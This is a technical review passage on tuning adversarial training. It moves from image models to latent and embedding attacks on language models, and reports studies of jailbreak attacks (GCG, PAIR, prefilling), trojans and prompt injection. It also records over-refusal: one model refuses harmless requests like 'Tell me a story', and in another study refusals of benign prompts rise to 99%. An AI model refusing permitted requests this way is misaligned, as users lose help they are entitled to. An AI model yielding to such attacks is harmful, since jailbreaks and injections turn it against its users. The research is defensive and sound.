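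Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, measured the problem on a larger scale. They trained networks on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with 19,208 combinations of settings, using about 50,000 GPU hours. Most of their networks trained on clean images first and attacked images afterwards, and they asked whether the two phases should share a learning rate, momentum and batch size. Allowing different values raises the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560.

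Using separate values for the adversarial phase lowered the best configuration's error by a relative average of 9% on clean images and 5% on attacked ones. A 5% relative reduction lowers an error rate of 50% to 47.5%, which is about as large a gain as many new methods achieve. The largest improvements came with lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase, which fits the idea that a pretrained network needs only small adjustments.

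Mendes and colleagues made the search up to 2.1 times faster by first trying settings with a quicker attack, such as FGSM, and using the results to predict which would do well with full PGD. This shortcut depends on similar settings working well with both attacks, and one-step training can collapse for reasons specific to it. *Bag of Tricks* offers some support for the shortcut, since raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 also improved one-step training, by 1.07 points under AutoAttack. But Mendes and colleagues didn't include weight decay, the setting that mattered most in *Bag of Tricks*, in their search, and none of their runs lasted more than 16 epochs.

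### Learning rates in theory

Most of these values come from trial and error, and theory offers little help in choosing them. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied why adversarial training responds differently to the learning rate. (The step size in their title is that of the weights, not of the attack.) They began with a linear classifier, where the worst attack has an exact formula. For labels $y=\pm1$, the training loss on an attacked input is

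$$\log\big(1+e^{-y\,x^{\top}w+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big).$$

In ordinary training on separable data, a large constant learning rate makes the loss fluctuate at first, but the loss later falls steadily and can do so faster than with a small rate. Feng and Paudice prove that under attack the loss may never settle into this steady fall. For any attack radius and any number of updates, there is a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed positive level after those updates and continues to rise from time to time indefinitely. The likely cause is the term $\|w\|_1$, which has a kink wherever a weight is zero, so large steps can keep moving the weight back and forth across zero.

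They also tracked sharpness in neural networks, which is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ becomes unstable once the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 20 for a rate of 0.1. In ordinary training, sharpness rises to about that limit and stays there. In adversarial training, it rose at first and then fell well below the limit, with oscillations.

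A learning rate that works on clean images may therefore not work for adversarial training. The experiments used full-batch gradient descent, though, and the paper's theory doesn't give a better learning rate for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

### One dataset and one radius

Pang and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for other datasets or methods. Nearly all their tests use CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without extra data. They report the spread over five runs only for retuned TRADES, so the half-point effects of Softplus or label smoothing are much less certain than the effect of weight decay. Changing one setting at a time also misses settings that only help in combination.

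The best weight decay certainly doesn't carry over. These are the fixed values that Ghiasi and colleagues found by search on six datasets, with accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Best fixed decay | Fixed (%) | Adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.0000005 | 44.16 | 47.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 22.53 | 27.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00089 | 45.19 | 50.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.00089 | 78.73 | 79.24 |
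| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.00211 | 16.73 | 19.74 |
| Flowers | 0.005 | 32.35 | 39.22 |

The smallest and largest weight decay values differ by a factor of 10,000, and both come from a ResNet-18. On SVHN, the best fixed weight decay was close to zero. Copying the CIFAR-10 value of 0.0005 to a new dataset could therefore repeat the mistake that *Bag of Tricks* exposed.

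## Inner attacks inside language models

Language models need a different inner attack because they read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and PGD can't move one token slightly towards another. The attack can instead take gradient steps on the vectors of numbers that the model computes from the tokens. These are the embeddings, one for each token, and the hidden activations, which every later layer computes.

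Attacking the text itself takes far more computation than attacking the embeddings. R2D2, a method by Mazeika and colleagues, adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and improves the string with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which tests 512 candidate changes at each step. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,570 forward and backward passes for one example with five GCG steps, compared with 20 for ten gradient steps on the embeddings.

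The radius is harder to choose for hidden activations than for images. All pixel values share one scale, and people can judge whether a change of 8/255 is visible. Hidden activations have no such scale, because some neurons vary much more than others and the vectors' lengths differ between layers and models. Many altered activations also don't correspond to any possible text, so a large radius may train the model against attacks that no user could carry out.

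### Attacks without a target

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, attacked the hidden activations. If $f$ is the part of the network before the attacked layer and $g$ the part after it, latent adversarial training (LAT) solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big).$$

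Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models against failures that developers haven't found, including trojans, which are hidden triggers planted through poisoned training data. Their attack therefore had no specific target and only made the correct output less likely. They attacked layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in the chat model Llama-2-7B. They trained with several radii and clipped the altered activations to the range in the current batch.

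On ImageNet, LAT improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to unfamiliar attacks 68% more than training with pixel attacks did. In text classification, its advantage over training with embedding attacks was only about 1%. For the chat model, the group measured the loss on undesirable text, not compliance with harmful requests, and the results were mixed. On one dataset, training with embedding attacks removed trojans better than LAT did. Under some settings, both methods strengthened a trojan.

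Casper and colleagues also compared layers in the text classifier, setting the radius to a fixed proportion of the activations' size. Most early layers worked fairly well, and layer 3 worked best. Scaling the radius by each neuron's standard deviation made no clear difference. They acknowledge that LAT needs more tuning than ordinary adversarial training and that its radius is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

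### Steering the model towards a harmful answer

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a target. Each training example has a harmful request, a refusal $c$ and a harmful answer $r$. The attack minimizes

$$-\log P(r\mid\delta)-\log\big(1-P(c\mid\delta)\big),$$

which makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The model then trains on the same loss with $r$ and $c$ swapped, plus a loss on harmless conversations that preserves its general ability. PGD perturbs only the request, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Each layer has its own $\ell_2$ limit, which bounds the length of the perturbation vector, and the group chose the limits by a sweep.

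These results are for Llama-3-8B, in per cent. The LAT version also attacks the embeddings. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, prefilling supplies the start of the model's answer, and MMLU is a general knowledge test.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Harmful answers, prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
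| Harmful answers, GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Targeted LAT cut the success rates of all three attacks by about half or more compared with refusal training, but it lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. An untargeted version was much less effective against prefilling and GCG, but it harmed general ability less. The absolute success rates depend heavily on the automated grader. With a different grader, GCG's success rate against the original model was 59.6% instead of 19.7%.

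LAT took nine times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The difference in computing time between LAT and R2D2 is smaller than this 700-fold difference in passes, because graphics cards can run many of the passes in R2D2's GCG attack at once. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as LAT.

The suitable radius also depends on the layer. When the group used LAT to help a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, moving the attack to an earlier layer required a smaller radius. Otherwise, the attack prevented the model from unlearning at all.

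### Attacks on the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked only the embeddings, with ten steps of

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log P(r\mid x+\delta)\big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ was 0.001 or 0.0001, depending on the model. The paper sets the $\ell_2$ radius relative to the average size of the model's embeddings to give it a meaningful unit, but reports its value inconsistently. For two models, the text gives a radius of 0.1, while the list of settings for one training method gives 0.3.

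They trained with two methods. CAT raises the probability of a refusal under attack, lowers that of the harmful answer, and mixes in seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. CAPO needs no ordinary examples because it limits how far the model can move. It compares the log-probabilities of the two answers with those of the original model, and minimizes

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{P(c\mid x+\delta)}{P_0(c\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(r\mid x+\delta)}{P_0(r\mid x)}.$$

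With $\beta=0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2, so the refusal should gain a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, over the harmful answer. A larger gain raises the loss again.

The table gives percentages. The attack results come from 40 harmful requests, so one request counts for 2.5 points.

| Model | Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | none | 25 | 40 | 97.5 | 69.4 |
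| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5 | 40 | 65 | 67.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 90 | 67.2 |
| Gemma-2B | none | 70 | 27.5 | 100 | 38.9 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5 | 15 | 100 | 38.3 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 12.5 | 100 | 37.5 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 87.5 | 90 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5 | 77.5 | 100 | 50.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 61.7 |

Training with attacks on embeddings clearly protected models against GCG, which changes tokens. It protected them much less reliably against PAIR, which rewrites requests, and CAT gave Phi-3-Mini no protection against PAIR. The attack is needed during training, because CAPO without it changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points.

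The R2D2 model stopped GCG completely but refused more than half of the harmless requests, including "Tell me a story". MMLU scores usually don't show this problem, because the usual test omits the chat format in which the model learned to refuse. With the chat format, it refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions.

The headline figure of 299 times less computation than R2D2 is for CAPO. By the same count, CAT uses about 700 times less. Part of the saving comes from attacking fewer examples, since R2D2 attacks 64,000 in a full run, CAPO about 23,000 and CAT about 6,200. Per example, the saving is a factor of 128.5.

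One attack step may be enough. One-step CAPO reduced GCG's success rate against Gemma-2B by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten-step CAPO, but it lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. One-step training showed no sign of the collapse it suffers on images, although this was tested on only one model with one attack.

The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on the effect of the radius. The main text reports that a larger radius made models more robust and less capable. The appendix describes GCG's loss falling from 14.9 to nearly zero, which means that GCG succeeded, and MMLU rising from zero to 0.39 as the radius grew from 0.0125 to 0.1. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to embedding attacks and robustness to GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four models.

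### Later settings and tests

Later work does not use a standard radius. The table shows the attack settings in three papers from 2026: *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues), and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*.

| Source | Attacked layers | $\ell_2$ radius | Steps |
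|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | embeddings, 8, 16, 24 | 6 | 16 |
| Merzouk and colleagues | embeddings, 8, 16, 24, 30 | 6 | 16 |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | four, at 20% to 90% of depth | 2 | 8 |

Some of these attacks may never reach the full radius they are allowed. A step that moves each of $k$ coordinates by $\alpha$ has length $\alpha\sqrt{k}$. The first paper in the table uses a step size of 0.001, so for a typical activation with 4,096 coordinates, 16 steps move it a distance of at most $16\times0.001\times64\approx1.02$. If the limit of 6 applies to each token separately, the model in effect trains at a radius of about 1, just as an image model trains at a smaller radius when its PGD attack takes too few steps.

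Merzouk and colleagues tuned their settings, including the attack radius, on Qwen3-8B and reused them unchanged for two other models. Their training still made Llama-3-8B more resistant to attacks, so the same radius can work for more than one model.

They also found that standard LAT raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts that look toxic from 53% to 99%. In the 2024 experiments, 99.8% of harmless requests were answered, but those requests were easier, and the original Llama-3 had answered all of them. Their own version of LAT trains the model to reject 66 statements about personality, such as "I insult people", while under attack. The resulting model refused 66% of the toxic-looking prompts and kept the success rate of most attacks near zero.

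In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate that eight attack steps take about two thirds of LAT's computation for classifiers built on language models. They compute the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feedforward neurons removed, then apply it to the full model. This saves about 20% of the computation per training step. Combined with a more efficient way to update the model, it saves 29.6% but moderately reduces robustness.

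The clearest negative result comes from *SecPO* (2026), which studies prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. *SecPO* compares ways of training Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. After training on fixed text, with no inner attack, injections succeeded 1.8% of the time. After training with embedding attacks, they succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time across six versions. In one of these versions, going from five attack steps to ten lowered the injection success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 45.2% to 25.9%.

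Embedding attacks have also gained some support. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains in theory why they can protect against altered text, with a bound that depends on the radius. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding attacks with text attacks and reports much better robustness than earlier methods. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT's running time is comparable to that of CAT and CAPO. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that LAT concentrates refusal in a few directions of the activations, with mixed effects on robustness.

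### A persistent attack on a model's parameters

An inner attack can also target the model's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) uses one to study how a language model works, rather than to protect it from users. Its method, VPD, splits the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into 38,912 simple parts, about 10,000 of which are used. For each token, a second network predicts how important each part is. If the predictions are right, removing any combination of unimportant parts should leave the output nearly unchanged.

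The attack looks for a combination that changes it. For a part with predicted importance $g$, the attack chooses a number $r$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the part by

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r.$$

The attack can shrink each part to as little as a fraction $g$ of its size, where $g$ is the part's predicted importance. A part with $g=0.3$ can shrink to 30% of its size, while one with $g=1$ stays intact. Within these limits, the attack maximizes the KL divergence between the original output and the altered one. The permitted region has a natural scale here, from complete removal to no change. Predicting $g=1$ for every part would prevent the attack from changing anything, so training also penalizes high importance.

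When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random removals alone, an adversarial search could still make the output worse than random. A full search on every batch would take too much computation, so they keep one set of values for $r$ throughout training and improve it with three gradient steps on each batch. With a learning rate of 0.01, three steps move each value by roughly 0.03, which would achieve very little from a fresh start, since crossing the whole range takes about 30 batches. ATTA and some one-step methods for images also reuse perturbations.

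Bushnaq and colleagues call this persistent attack efficient but "not principled". As the decomposition changes, it could trap the attack at a poor local maximum. The training loss would then look good even though other removals still changed the output. They therefore test with new values for every batch and more steps, and recommend a lower learning rate when the number of steps rises. The test shares one value per part across the whole batch. These are the results for 128 texts:

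| Steps in the test attack | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. The decomposition is fairly robust to 20 steps but fails completely at 160.

But complete robustness may be the wrong goal. Suppose 50 unused parts each add 0.01 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.01. Their effects cancel, but an attack that removes only the second group raises the output by 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count such finely chosen noise as a fault, so the test shares its values across texts. This makes noise in any single text harder to exploit, so the collapse at 160 steps probably also reflects some real faults in the decomposition.
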